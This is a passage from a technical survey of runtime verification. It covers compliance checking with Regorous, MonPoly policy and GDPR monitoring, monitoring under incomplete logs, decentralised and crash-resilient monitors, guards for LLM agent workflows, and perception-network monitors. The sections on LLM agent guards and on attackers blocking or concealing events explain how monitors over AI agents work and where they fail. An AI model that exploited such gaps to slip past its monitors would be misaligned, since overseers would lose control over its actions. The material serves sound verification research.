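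Regorous keeps two sets of statements for each step of a trace, one for the facts and one for the duties in force, so a duty can stay in the second set even if the facts violate it. Regorous also distinguishes duties by how people fulfil them. Under the Australian telecommunications code of 2012, a supplier must acknowledge an emailed complaint within two working days. This is an achievement obligation, which the supplier fulfils by doing the required thing once. A supplier that misses the deadline violates the obligation but must still acknowledge the complaint. The code also prohibits certain debt-collection measures over a disputed amount while the complaint is unresolved. This is a maintenance obligation, which a single lapse violates.

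Regorous mainly checks processes before a company uses them. People first annotate each task with its effects. The tool then generates the possible traces, works through each one task by task, and uses a rule engine to determine which duties come into force. It carries unfinished duties forward and reports which ones the process fulfils, violates or compensates. It can check the events in a log the same way.

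Most of the work is preparation. Governatori reports a test on the code's complaints section, which has about 100 clauses and uses some 120 defined terms. Translating it by hand produced 176 rules. The company that took part had no formal process models, so its staff had to help draw them. Checking the largest of the six models, with 41 tasks, took about 40 seconds on a laptop, and the other five took seconds. Regorous detected breaches that the company already knew about and some that were new to its analysts.

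The 176 rules needed only seven priorities between them. Achievement obligations were by far the most common type of duty, numbering 90, compared with 11 maintenance obligations. Metric temporal logic can directly express many achievement obligations, such as "do this within two days". The code is therefore weaker evidence that deontic logic is needed than the privacy act, which Governatori designed to combine permissions with compensation.

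### Data policies at Nokia and Google

David Basin's group took the temporal route and wrote its policies in MFOTL, the logic with time limits and data that MonPoly monitors. In *Correct and Efficient Policy Monitoring, a Retrospective*, by Basin, Krstić and colleagues, the typical security policy has the form

G ∀x (action(x) → authorised(x)).

For example, a user may act on a file only if the user has a role that permits the action. The monitor looks up roles and privileges as data, which is a practical way to represent permissions as explicit propositions.

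The group's first large study concerned a Nokia campaign that collected locations, calls and text messages from participants' phones. The policies allowed the data to go only to certain systems and required it to be anonymised before sharing. If someone asked for data to be deleted, the relevant systems had to delete it. These rules are prohibitions and achievement obligations, and none of them involves the interaction between permission and compensation that makes the privacy act difficult.

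The Nokia data came from several logs, and their timestamps didn't fully determine the order of events. If a transfer and an anonymisation have the same timestamp, either may have come first. Checking every possible order can take far too long, so Basin and colleagues merged events with equal timestamps into a single point and wrote the policies in a part of MFOTL for which this is safe.

A later study at Google covered two years of logs from about 35,000 computers, containing 26 billion events. Its policies governed, for example, the age of login tokens and the software employees used to access sensitive resources. For each policy, 1,000 computers split the log into 10,000 slices and ran MonPoly on them, which took 2 to 12 hours. *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) reports that Google's logs contained 100 times as many events as Nokia's, so the Nokia study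 covered roughly 260 million events.

### How much of the GDPR a monitor can check

Laws, unlike company policies, are not usually written for computer systems. In *Monitoring the GDPR*, Arfelt, Basin and Debois went through all 99 articles of the European Union's data protection law to find those that a monitor could check. They classified 47 articles as having no bearing on whether a particular organisation complies, because these deal with matters such as supervisory authorities and penalties. Another 33 concern the organisation itself, for example its duty to appoint a data protection officer, and leave no regular trace in its systems.

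That leaves 19 articles. Arfelt and colleagues wrote formulas for parts of eight of them, and a monitor can check the formulas for seven. Those seven are 7% of the articles in the law, but more than a third of those that govern how an organisation handles data, and they include some of the articles with the highest fines. Most of the others depend on content, such as whether data is accurate or a notice is clear. A monitor can confirm that a notice was sent, but a person has to read it to judge whether it is clear.

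The rule on withdrawing consent has nearly the same form as the file server's rule on withdrawn approvals:

use → (O legal_grounds ∨ (¬revoke S consent)).

An organisation may use data if it has ever had another legal basis, or if the person has consented and not since revoked consent. The right to erasure becomes deletion_request → F[0,30d] delete, which requires deletion within 30 days of a request. A monitor can't check the eighth article, which includes the rule that organisations may not keep data for longer than necessary. Arfelt and colleagues write this rule as collect → F delete, which requires eventual deletion but sets no deadline. It is a liveness property, so no finite log can violate it.

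The formula for the right to object seems to contain a mistake:

use → (¬object S legal_grounds).

In their notation, *legal_grounds* covers every legal basis except consent, which has its own predicate. An organisation that relies only on consent would therefore break this formula every time it used the data, even if nobody had objected. The formula should apply only when the organisation relies on a legal basis that people can object to.

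Arfelt and colleagues ran MonPoly on a log from the Dreyer Foundation, which gives grants to projects in law and architecture. The log had 12,151 events from 587 applications. MonPoly processed it almost instantly and found 17 violations. In seven cases, the foundation received an applicant's bank account number before it had approved the grant, and so before it had a legal basis for holding the number. In another case, it paid a grant with no recorded approval. Eight applicants withdrew, but the foundation never deleted their applications. The last violation was a payment recorded after the case was closed. The log predates the GDPR, so the foundation had not broken the law at the time.

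The foundation's software didn't record events called "consent" or "delete", so Arfelt and colleagues inferred them from other entries, using their knowledge of the process. They counted the arrival of an application as consent, because the form required applicants to tick a box. They also counted a rejection notice as the deletion of the application. If the foundation had kept its rejected applications, MonPoly would not have detected it.

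Even legal experts can miss errors in a formalised law. Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić (2024), in *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification*, converted 966 formulas into MFOTL from DAPRECO, an existing formalisation of the GDPR in a logic designed for norms. Legal experts had validated a small part of DAPRECO, including Article 7(1), which requires an organisation that relies on consent to be able to demonstrate it. After the conversion, Hublet and colleagues noticed that the formula imposed this duty only if the person gave consent at the moment of processing. If the organisation used the data a day later, the formula would require nothing. They fixed the problem by adding the operator "once" before the consent.

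Hublet and colleagues blame the error partly on the complicated way the original logic represents time. A deontic logic can therefore misrepresent the timing of a duty, just as LTL can misrepresent permissions. They consider their own study preliminary because it involved no lawyers.

### Logs that are incomplete or disagree

All these methods assume that the log is right, but logging can fail, files can become corrupted, and two components can disagree about whether something happened. If a monitor treats every event missing from the log as one that did not occur, a deletion whose approval record was lost looks the same as a deletion that was never approved.

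One remedy is a third truth value, "unknown". Suppose someone deletes a file at 15:00, and the log for 12:00 to 14:00 is missing. If the remaining log shows an approval at 9:00, "once approve" is true whatever happened during the gap. If it shows no approval, "once approve" is unknown, and so is the verdict on the deletion. The same applies when the monitor treats a disagreement between logs as a gap, for example when the server's log contains an approval that the approval system's log lacks. "Unknown" differs from the "undecided" of three-valued LTL, which concerns events that have not happened yet.

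Basin and colleagues describe a monitor of this kind for messages that arrive late or get lost. When missing information arrives, an unknown value can become true or false, but a true or false value never changes, so the monitor never has to withdraw a verdict. However, it sometimes reports "unknown" unnecessarily. For example, if p is unknown, the usual truth tables also make "p or not p" unknown, although it is true whether p is true or false.

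*A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (2011) instead simplifies the policy as far as the log allows and keeps the remainder to check when more of the log is available. The method is expressive enough for HIPAA, the American health-records law, but had not been implemented when the paper was written. For business processes, *Abducing Compliance of Incomplete Event Logs* (Chesani, De Masellis and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes strong compliance from conditional compliance, which depends on assumptions about events missing from the log. The bank's loan case 18, which has a payout but no recorded decision, could be conditionally compliant, on the assumption that someone made the decision and forgot to log it.

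Some laws do not allow this benefit of the doubt. Under Article 7(1) of the GDPR, an organisation that has lost its record of a customer's consent may be in breach even if the customer did consent, because it can no longer demonstrate that consent.

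## Monitoring without a central observer

Approvals and deletions often happen on different machines. If an approval system records *approve* and *withdraw* while the file server records *delete*, a monitor attached to either machine receives only some of the events that the deletion rule covers. The simplest solution is to send every event to a central monitor, which can then read a single trace.

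Sending every observation to a central monitor is not always practical. *Decentralised LTL monitoring* (Bauer and Falcone, 2011) gives the example of a car that should warn its driver when it is moving fast and someone is sitting with their seat belt unfastened. Separate components report the speed, the pressure on each seat and the state of each belt. They share a communication bus with applications that can't tolerate delays, so a constant stream of sensor reports to a central monitor would interfere with them, and the central component would also cost money. In decentralised monitoring, each component has a local monitor, and the local monitors exchange only what they need to reach a verdict.

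How they can do this depends on whether the components share a clock. In a synchronous system, all components advance in common steps, and a message sent in one step arrives by the next. FlexRay, a bus used in cars, can work this way. In an asynchronous system, each component runs at its own speed and messages can take any amount of time to arrive. Francalanza, Pérez and Sánchez, in *Runtime Verification for Decentralized and Distributed Systems*, call systems with a shared clock "decentralised" and those without one "distributed", but other researchers use the two words loosely.

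### Rewriting the rule at every step

Bauer and Falcone's algorithm for synchronous systems builds on progression, which rewrites a formula after each event to express what remains to be fulfilled. Let σ be the set of atomic propositions true at the current step. The main rules are as follows.

| Formula | What remains after σ |
|---|---|
| p | true if p is in σ, otherwise false |
| ¬φ | the negation of what remains of φ |
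| φ ∨ ψ | what remains of φ, or what remains of ψ |
| X φ | φ |
| G φ | what remains of φ, and G φ |
| F φ | what remains of φ, or F φ |
| φ U ψ | what remains of ψ, or both what remains of φ and φ U ψ |

For example, the rule for G splits "always φ" into a check that φ holds now and a requirement that "always φ" holds from the next step on. If the whole formula simplifies to "true" or "false", that value is the verdict.

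A local monitor can't use the first rule for a proposition that belongs to another component. The server's monitor never observes approvals, so it can't infer that none has been given. Bauer and Falcone therefore let a monitor replace p with "false" only if p belongs to its own component. Otherwise, the monitor replaces p with Y p, which means "p held one step ago". At the next step, Y p refers to the past, and the monitor on p's component can evaluate it from memory. If another step passes before it is evaluated, the formula becomes Y Y p, and so on.

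At every step, each monitor uses "and" to join its own formula with any it has received, then rewrites the result using the events it can observe. If the result is true or false, the monitor reports a verdict. If the result still contains open questions about the past, the monitor sends the whole formula to another that can resolve the oldest question. It then keeps only a placeholder until it receives another formula.

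Suppose nobody may delete files while an audit freeze is in force. The rule φ is G ¬(frozen ∧ delete). Monitor A, on the audit system, observes whether *frozen* is true, and monitor B, on the file server, observes whether *delete* is true. Both start with φ.

| Step | What happens | Formula of monitor A | Formula of monitor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | freeze in force, no deletion | ¬Y delete ∧ φ (sent to B) | φ |
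| 1 | freeze in force, deletion | placeholder | ¬Y frozen ∧ φ (sent to A) |
| 2 | freeze lifted, no deletion | false | placeholder |

At step 0, monitor A detects the freeze, so the rule holds only if there was no deletion. A can't check this, so it sends the remaining formula to B. Monitor B detects no deletion, which is enough for it to establish that the rule holds at this step. At step 1, B resolves A's formula using its stored record that there was no deletion at step 0. B also detects a new deletion, so whether the rule holds at step 1 depends on whether the freeze is in force, and B sends that formula to A. At step 2, A receives the formula and looks up step 1 in its memory. The freeze was in force then, so the formula becomes false and A reports the violation, even though the freeze has since ended.

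A central monitor would have detected the violation at step 1, after receiving two messages from each component. The local monitors needed one more step but only two messages in total.

### How late and how many messages

Bauer and Falcone prove that, in a system with n components, a local monitor reaches the verdict at most n steps after a central monitor would, and no monitor has to store a record of more than the last n steps. The delay grows with n because a monitor sends its formula to only one other monitor at a time. If the formula depends on observations from several components, the monitors have to pass it from one to the next. In their example with three components, F(a ∧ b ∧ c) becomes true at step 1, and the monitors detect this at step 3.

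The proof assumes that a monitor detects when a formula can no longer be satisfied, as with the bank's F pay ∧ G ¬pay. The rewriting rules alone leave that formula unchanged at every step without a payout, so the local monitors would also need a satisfiability check like the one Winkler and colleagues used.

Bauer and Falcone compared the two arrangements in a simulator called DecentMon, using three components with one proposition each. They generated 1,000 random formulas of each size, and another 1,000 for each of nine common specification patterns. The table shows averages for some of these groups. The delay is the number of extra steps the local monitors needed.

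| Formulas | Messages, central | Messages, local | Ratio | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random, size 1 | 4.1 | 1.0 | 24% | 0.27 |
| random, size 6 | 35.4 | 9.9 | 28% | 0.56 |
| "universal" pattern | 291.1 | 11.1 | 4% | 0.63 |
| "precedence" pattern | 672.3 | 53.7 | 8% | 0.61 |
| "response" pattern | 1,908.9 | 360.3 | 19% | 0.26 |
| "response chain" pattern | 1,743.6 | 377.6 | 22% | 0.34 |

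The average delay was less than one step, far below the worst case. The savings in messages are harder to interpret because a message to the central monitor contains one component's events for one step, whereas a message between local monitors contains a whole formula, which may be much longer. In the central arrangement, every component also sends a message at every step, even if nothing has happened there. The central monitor would need fewer messages if components reported only changes. On a real bus, the local monitors could therefore save much less bandwidth than the ratios suggest.

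Later work tried to control the size of what monitors exchange. El-Hokayem and Falcone (2018), in *On the Monitoring of Decentralized Specifications*, replace the travelling formula with a data structure of predictable size that tracks an automaton's execution. Colombo and Falcone instead assign each part of the formula to a fixed component, which passes its result to the component responsible for the next larger part. According to Francalanza and colleagues, the delay then depends on how deeply the formula is nested. A later version of this method tolerates slow messages but still requires a shared clock.

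### Order without a shared clock

Without a shared clock, there may be no way for the components to determine which of two events came first. Suppose the approval system approves a deletion and sends the server a message, then withdraws the approval and sends a second message. If the server deletes the file before the second message arrives, the order of the deletion and the withdrawal may be unclear.

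The components can establish causal order. One event causally precedes another if both happen on the same machine and the first comes earlier, if the first is the sending of a message and the second is its receipt, or if a chain of such steps leads from the first to the second. Two events are concurrent if neither causally precedes the other.

Vector clocks track this order. Each machine stores one counter for every machine in the system and increases its own counter at every event. It attaches all its counters to each message it sends. The receiver compares these with its own counters and keeps the larger value for each machine, then increases its own counter because receiving a message is also an event. In the table below, the first number in each clock belongs to the approval system and the second to the server.

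| Event | Machine | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| approve | approval system | (1, 0) |
| send "approved" | approval system | (2, 0) |
| receive "approved" | server | (2, 1) |
| withdraw | approval system | (3, 0) |
| delete | server | (2, 2) |
| send "withdrawn" | approval system | (4, 0) |
| receive "withdrawn" | server | (4, 3) |

The deletion has the clock (2, 2), so its causal past contains the first two events of the approval system. The approval was the first event, so it precedes the deletion, but the withdrawal was the third, so it does not. The deletion doesn't precede the withdrawal either, because the withdrawal's clock counts no events on the server. The deletion and the withdrawal are therefore concurrent, even if a wall clock would have shown the withdrawal five seconds before the deletion.

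One way to check a rule for the whole system is to consider every order of events compatible with the causal order. For the audit freeze, a monitor would look for a possible moment at which the freeze was in force and the server deleted a file. The number of possible moments grows quickly. If six machines each record ten events and exchange no messages, the system could have passed through 11⁶ combinations of local states, or about 1.8 million. Francalanza and colleagues report that this search is NP-hard even for quite simple conditions, and even when a central monitor has all the local histories. Researchers have found efficient methods for restricted classes of conditions.

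Sen, Vardhan and colleagues (2004), in *Efficient decentralized monitoring of safety in distributed systems*, avoid the search by changing what a rule refers to. In their logic, past-time distributed temporal logic (PT-DTL), every formula belongs to one process and describes the system as far as that process knows it. The logic has the usual past-time operators and an operator @. At the server, @approvals φ means the value that φ had at the latest event of the approval system in the server's causal past. The deletion rule with withdrawals becomes a formula for the server:

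delete → @approvals(¬withdraw S approve).

When the server deletes the file, the latest state it knows of is the one after the approval. The inner formula was true in that state, so the deletion obeys the rule. If the server deletes another file after the second message arrives, it breaks the rule. The operator can also refer to a number on another machine, for example to require that the server delete no more files than the approval system's current limit.

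Each local monitor evaluates the formulas about its own process, using the recurrence for "since" and similar ones for the other operators. It also keeps a knowledge vector, which contains the latest known value of each remote formula and a counter for its age. The monitor attaches this vector to every message its process already sends, so it sends no messages of its own. The receiving monitor replaces any of its own entries that are older. News of a withdrawal can therefore reach the server through a third machine that has more recent information from the approval system.

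A PT-DTL monitor evaluates a process using only information that could have reached it. It therefore doesn't report a violation when the server misses a withdrawal it couldn't have known about, but this may not be what the company wanted. The rule alone can't make a withdrawal take effect at once. For that, the company would have to change the protocol, for example by making the server query the approval system before every deletion and making withdrawals wait until the deletion is finished. The monitors also depend on messages between processes, so if the approval system sends nothing for a week, the server's monitor uses week-old values.

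### When monitors crash

These methods assume that every monitor keeps running and that every message arrives. *A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains* (2018) found that most work on distributed systems makes such assumptions. Bauer and Falcone's algorithm depends on them heavily. In the audit example, both monitors hold only placeholders while the message from step 1 is on its way. If the bus loses that message, neither monitor has the rule any more, so neither can report a violation.

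Fraigniaud, Rajsbaum and Travers (2014), in *On the Number of Opinions Needed for Fault-Tolerant Run-Time Monitoring*, ask how many different opinions monitors must be able to express if any of them may crash. In their model, each monitor observes one value, writes it to a shared memory and reads what the others have written so far. Because the others may have crashed, it then outputs an opinion from a fixed set without waiting for them. A separate interpretation classifies each possible collection of opinions as "legal" or "illegal".

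Their main example is leader election, in which every process names a leader. The outcome is legal if all the processes that have appeared name the same leader and that leader is one of them. Suppose process 1 names process 2, and no other process has appeared. The outcome is illegal so far. If process 2 then appears and names itself, the outcome becomes legal. If process 3 then appears and names itself, the outcome becomes permanently illegal.

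Two opinions are too few for this property. Suppose there are three processes and process 1 names itself as leader. If monitor 1 sees no other process, the outcome is legal, so monitor 1 has to output an opinion that means "legal" on its own, say green. Process 2 names either process 1 or process 3. If monitor 2 sees no other process, the outcome is illegal in both cases because the leader that process 2 names has not appeared, so monitor 2 has to output the other opinion, red.

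When both monitors run at varying speeds, a known theorem on shared memory implies that their possible executions form a chain in which each execution looks the same as the next to at least one monitor. At one end of the chain, monitor 1 sees only itself and outputs green. At the other end, monitor 2 sees only itself and outputs red. Some execution along the chain must therefore have one monitor output green and the other red. This combination has to mean "legal" if process 2 named process 1, because the two processes agree, but "illegal" if process 2 named process 3, so no interpretation can satisfy both requirements.

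A third opinion solves the problem. A monitor outputs green if all the processes it sees agree on a leader that it also sees, red if they disagree, and orange if they agree on a leader that has not appeared. The outcome is legal if there is at least one green and no red. Orange lets a monitor report that the leader is missing without ruling out that it may still appear.

Fraigniaud and colleagues generalise this with the alternation number, the largest number of configurations in a growing sequence that switches between legal and illegal at every step. Leader election has an alternation number of three. They prove that, for every k up to the number of monitors, some property with alternation number k needs at least k opinions, and they give a general monitor that never needs more than k + 1. A simple property can have a high alternation number. If each new monitor reports either a new request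 or the answer to the previous one, the rule "all requests have answers" alternates between violated and satisfied with each report, so with n monitors its alternation number is n.

The 2014 result covers processes that each produce a single value. Bonakdarpour, Fraigniaud and colleagues extend the approach to LTL in *Decentralized Asynchronous Crash-Resilient Runtime Verification*. They show that 2⌈k/2⌉ + 4 truth values are enough for any formula with alternation number k.

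### When someone suppresses the evidence

Even a monitor that never crashes needs a third verdict if an attacker can block messages. Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence*, prove that no monitor can then have all of the following properties:

- It is sound, so it never reports full compliance when there was a violation, and never reports a violation when there was none.
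- It is decisive, so it never answers "unknown".
- It is available, so it answers by every deadline.

Suppose two servers together may delete no more than 100 files per hour. The first reports 60 deletions, and the monitor receives nothing from the second. The second server may have deleted nothing, or it may have deleted 50 files while an attacker blocked its reports. The monitor has received the same messages in both cases, so if it has to choose between "violation" and "no violation" by the deadline, it will be wrong in one of them. The theorem applies to rules whose violation can be shown by a finite set of events from at least two machines. It doesn't apply if the monitor can wait indefinitely, or if messages have a maximum delay, because silence beyond that delay is informative.

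A monitor that always answered "unknown" would be sound and available but useless, so Kekatos and colleagues work out what a monitor needs to give definite answers. If each server numbers its events and the monitor has received 41 and 43, it can establish that event 42 exists and has not arrived. A gap in the numbers can't reveal the loss of the most recent event, so each server also sends a regular beacon with its highest event number so far and the current time. If the beacon gives 50 and the monitor has everything up to 48, two events are missing. If no beacon arrives within a time limit, the monitor can only mark the server as unavailable, which may be wrong if the network is slow.

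One such message per server and reporting period is enough, however many events occur. It is also the minimum, because a monitor that receives nothing from a server can't rule out a violation there. Beacons matter especially for the deletion rule, because ordinary events can't prove that an approval is missing. A beacon from the approval system can, because it shows that the monitor has every approval recorded up to that time.

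Kekatos and colleagues tested their protocol on a swarm of surveillance robots whose missions a large language model planned. Under deliberate faults, the protocol never reported full compliance when there had been a violation, while a coordinator that used whatever messages arrived made that error three times. The core proofs assume that the attacker can block or delay events but that no machine forges or conceals its own events. A compromised server that deletes files without recording the deletions would defeat the beacons, and only an independent witness could expose it.

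### Guards for workflows of LLM agents

Several LLM agents that work on one task also form an asynchronous system. They run in parallel, exchange messages, and take unpredictable amounts of time to answer. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) presents a language for such systems and a Python implementation called ZipperGen. A developer writes one workflow for all the agents, and ZipperGen derives a local program for each. Each participant, which may be a human, has a lifeline, the sequence of its own events. Messages between two lifelines arrive in the order they were sent. The language treats language-model calls, tool calls and human decisions as steps and makes no assumptions about their results. Every branch in the workflow has an owner, the one lifeline that decides which path to take.

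In one example, a planner writes a plan and decides whether it needs review. If it does, the planner sends the plan to a human reviewer and then, without waiting for the review, to an executor. The reviewer sends a critique and the executor sends a result to an orchestrator, which writes the final summary. The executor may finish before the reviewer has opened the plan. If the orchestrator processed messages in the order they arrived, it would then process the result before the critique, which the workflow doesn't allow, and could get stuck. ZipperGen therefore makes the planner send the orchestrator an extra message about which branch it chose, so that the orchestrator waits for the critique before processing the result.

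Bollig and colleagues prove that the derived programs can't deadlock. The proof also covers well-formed workflows that a language model writes while the system is running. They checked all their results with Lean, a proof assistant that verifies every step. The guarantee covers only the structure of the communication. In the example, the workflow is written so that the executor can carry out the plan before the human has criticised it. A developer can instead require a human decision before an action, but the order alone doesn't ensure that the human approved the action.

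*Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (2026) adds guards, which are past-time formulas that express conditions on what has happened so far. The lifeline that owns a guard evaluates it at run time, using a method adapted from the knowledge vectors of Sen and colleagues. Each lifeline keeps a vector clock and its latest view of the values on the other lifelines. Every message carries both, so the receiver can detect which of its views are out of date. After each event, the monitor recomputes each formula's truth value from its parts, using the same kind of recurrence as for a single trace.

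A code review shows how such a guard behaves. Suppose an integrator agent may merge a change into a company's software if the reviewer has approved it and the tester has reported no failure:

@reviewer(approved) ∧ ¬@tester(failed).

The tester runs a quick test, which passes, and sends the result to the integrator. It then runs the full test, which fails, and sends that result too. Meanwhile the reviewer approves the change. The integrator receives the approval and the first test result, but the second is still in transit.

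| Tester's event | Number | In the integrator's causal past? |
|---|---|---|
| receive the change | 1 | yes |
| quick test passes | 2 | yes |
| send "passed" | 3 | yes |
| full test fails | 4 | no |
| send "failed" | 5 | no |

The integrator's vector clock has the value 3 for the tester, so its latest view of the tester contains no failure. The guard is therefore true, and the integrator merges a change that has already failed its test. The monitor evaluated the guard correctly, because the guard covers only the integrator's causal past, which doesn't include the failure.

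The correctness proof for Causal Past Logic orders the events of a run so that every cause comes before its effects, and any such order works. A guard's correct value therefore doesn't depend on which of two concurrent events happened first in wall-clock time. This makes the verdict reproducible, but it also means that the monitor can't take the failed test into account until a message about it arrives.

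The developer can prevent this particular merge by requiring evidence of success instead of the absence of a failure:

@reviewer(approved) ∧ @tester(full_test_passed).

This guard stays false until the integrator learns of a successful full test, so a delayed message can only delay the merge. The beacons of Kekatos and colleagues work similarly, because the monitor treats silence as missing evidence and not as a sign that all is well. However, the tester may have passed an earlier version of the change, so the guard would also have to check that the tested version matches the one the integrator is about to merge.

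Full vector clocks make messages longer because each message has to include a counter for every lifeline in the workflow, whereas Sen and colleagues include counters only for processes that some remote formula mentions. In exchange, the clocks number the events and show whether a given event is in a lifeline's past, which the correctness proof uses. The extra counters are unlikely to matter much for a handful of agents that each wait seconds for a language model.

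Neither guard can check whether the approval was justified. If the reviewer is a language model that overlooks a security hole, *approved* becomes true, every lifeline passes the value on correctly, and the integrator merges the faulty code.

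## Turning images and text into events a monitor can read

A guard on an LLM agent can evaluate *approved* only if it receives a signal when an approval happens. Classical monitors get such signals from exact definitions. MaC's event definitions tied "the gate is down" to the value of a program variable, and a bank's software labels each payout in its log. A car's software has no such variable for "a pedestrian is ahead". Its camera delivers an array of pixel values, and someone has to train a network to recognize which arrays show pedestrians. "The user consented" is just as hard to define in a chat, where users may express consent as "sure, go on" or "I suppose so, if there's no other way".

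Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, call the missing component a labelling function. Formally it is a function

L : (I × O)⁺ → 2^P,

where I and O are the possible inputs and outputs of the monitored system and P is the set of atomic propositions. L takes the inputs and outputs so far and returns the propositions that are true now. For images and free text, L is usually another learned model, so it is sometimes wrong.

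### A correct rule with a recogniser that is 95% accurate

Suppose a car must drive slowly whenever a pedestrian is ahead, written G(pedestrian → slow). The speedometer determines *slow*, and a network determines *pedestrian* from ten camera frames per second. The network is right in 95% of frames, whether or not a pedestrian is there. The car drives for an hour at normal speed on a road without pedestrians.

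The car never breaks the rule, and the monitor evaluates the formula exactly. But the network wrongly detects a pedestrian in about 1,800 of the 36,000 frames, and the monitor counts each as a violation. If the errors are independent, the chance of n frames without a false alarm is 0.95ⁿ, which falls below one half after 14 frames, or 1.4 seconds.

One remedy is to wait for several detections in a row. With Y for "one step ago", the rule for three frames becomes

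G((pedestrian ∧ Y pedestrian ∧ Y Y pedestrian) → slow).

Three independent errors in a row have a probability of 0.05³, or one in 8,000, so few false alarms remain.

However, neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so their errors are rarely independent. Suppose the network mistakes a certain advertising poster for a pedestrian, and each copy stays in view for two seconds, or 20 frames. If the car passes 90 copies in the hour, the network again gets 1,800 frames wrong, which is 95% accuracy. The table shows the expected false alarms per hour, counting an unbroken run of wrong frames as one alarm.

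| Detections required in a row | Independent errors | Posters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,710 | 90 |
| 3 | 4.3 | 90 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 90 |

Waiting for three or five detections doesn't suppress the alarms that the posters cause. For that, the monitor would have to wait for more than two seconds. At 20 metres per second, the car travels 40 metres in two seconds, which was its entire braking distance in the Simplex example. The accuracy figure alone isn't enough to tell which kind of error a network makes.

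### Checking detections against each other over time

A monitor can also check detections for implausible changes, which requires no record of what is really on the road. Timed quality temporal logic (TQTL) is a language for such checks. A TQTL formula can quantify over the objects in a frame and refer to each object's tracking number, class and detection confidence (*PerceMon*, 2021). A "freeze" operator stores the time of a frame so that the formula can compare it with the times of later frames. PerceMon is an online monitor for an extension, spatio-temporal quality logic (STQL), which also covers bounding boxes, the rectangles that a network draws around detected objects. For example, an STQL rule could require a pedestrian's box to overlap that pedestrian's box in the previous frame.

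*Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) presents a related language, Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic. One of its requirements is that every object in a frame still exist in the next two frames, within one second. In simplified notation, this is

G t. ∀i G((time since t ≤ 1 s ∧ frames since t ≤ 2) → present(i)),

where "t." freezes the current frame and i ranges over the objects in it. A network that independently misses a real pedestrian in 5% of frames would often break this rule. The chance that it misses the pedestrian in at least one of the next two frames is 1 − 0.95², or about 10%, so at ten frames per second there would be roughly one violation per second.

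Another requirement is that the network's confidence in an object must not fall below 90% of an earlier value. In the example, the network detects a car with confidences of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.64 in three successive frames. If only the first detection sets the threshold, it is 0.63 and the third frame passes. If every frame sets a new threshold, the second frame raises it to 0.81 and the third frame fails. The English requirement could easily leave open which frames set the threshold, just as the deletion policy left open how many files one approval covers.

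Objects can also disappear for good reasons. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022), which uses temporal checks to help identify faults, makes an exception for obstacles that leave the sensor's field of view. A pedestrian who walks behind a van would need another exception. The rules also depend on tracking numbers, so the monitor reports a disappearance if the tracking software gives the same pedestrian a new number.

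The posters pass these checks because the network detects them steadily for 20 frames. Consistency rules are therefore good at catching detections that flicker, but they can't catch a mistake the network repeats in every frame.

### Comparing activations with those from training

Other monitors use a network's internal activity. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, check whether an image activates the network much as its training images did. They monitor a layer near the output, where neurons tend to represent high-level features. The layer uses ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron counts as on if its value is positive and off otherwise, so each image produces a string of bits.

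After training, the developers run the training images through the network again. For each class, the monitor stores the patterns of the images the network classified correctly, then adds every pattern that differs from a stored one in at most γ bits. Cheng and colleagues call this set the γ-comfort zone. For example, if the only stored pattern is 001 and γ is 1, the zone also contains 101, 011 and 000. In operation, the monitor warns if an image's pattern lies outside the zone for the class the network chose. In their illustration, the network classifies a scooter as a car, and the monitor warns because no training image of a car produced a similar pattern.

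The monitor stores each zone as a binary decision diagram, a compact graph that represents a set of bit strings. Looking up a pattern takes time at most proportional to the number of monitored neurons, however large the zone is. In practice, the diagrams can handle only about 200 neurons, so for larger layers the developers select the neurons that most influence the classification.

Cheng and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and monitored a layer of 40 neurons. The network misclassified 1.19% of the validation images, or 119 per 10,000. The table gives their percentages as counts per 10,000 images.

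| γ | Warnings | Warnings about misclassified images | Share of the 119 errors with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 69% |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 37% |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 16% |

A larger comfort zone makes each warning more likely to be correct, but the monitor also misses more errors. At γ = 2, nearly a third of the warnings concern a real error, but 84% of the errors cause no warning.

The second test used German traffic signs, but the monitor covered only stop signs and tracked only a quarter of the layer's 84 neurons. At γ = 3 the monitor warned about 4.58% of the images, and the network had misclassified 54.54% of those. All the percentages published for this test are consistent with a set of 240 images. If so, the network misclassified 6 of the 11 images that triggered warnings, and 11 images are too few for a reliable estimate.

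*Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) uses ranges instead of bits. In the simplest version, the monitor stores the smallest and largest value of each neuron over the training data, and these ranges together form a box. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) defines this version alongside on-off patterns. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two training images give the values (0.2, 3.0) and (0.9, 1.1). A new image with the values (0.5, 7.0) lies outside the box, although both neurons are on, as they were in training. The box does include (0.9, 3.0), a combination that neither training image produced.

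Henzinger and his co-authors found that boxes detected novel inputs effectively on common image-classification benchmarks and needed little computation. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) considered other shapes, such as polyhedra, but kept boxes, partly because they need less computation.

Cheng and colleagues describe staying inside the comfort zone as a safety property. They stress that a warning is always genuine, in the sense that the network produced no similar pattern for a correctly classified training image of that class. But a warning doesn't mean that the car broke a rule about pedestrians, since the activation monitor may warn when the car stops correctly for someone in an unusual costume. It also gives no warning if the car speeds past a pedestrian whom the network recognises in the usual way. This monitor could miss the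 posters too, because an image that the network confuses with a pedestrian may activate the same features as a real pedestrian.

Activation monitors could help a temporal monitor by marking doubtful propositions. When the network's activation pattern is unfamiliar, the temporal monitor could treat *pedestrian* as unknown for that frame, as it would treat an event that falls in a gap in a log.

### Propositions defined by reference examples

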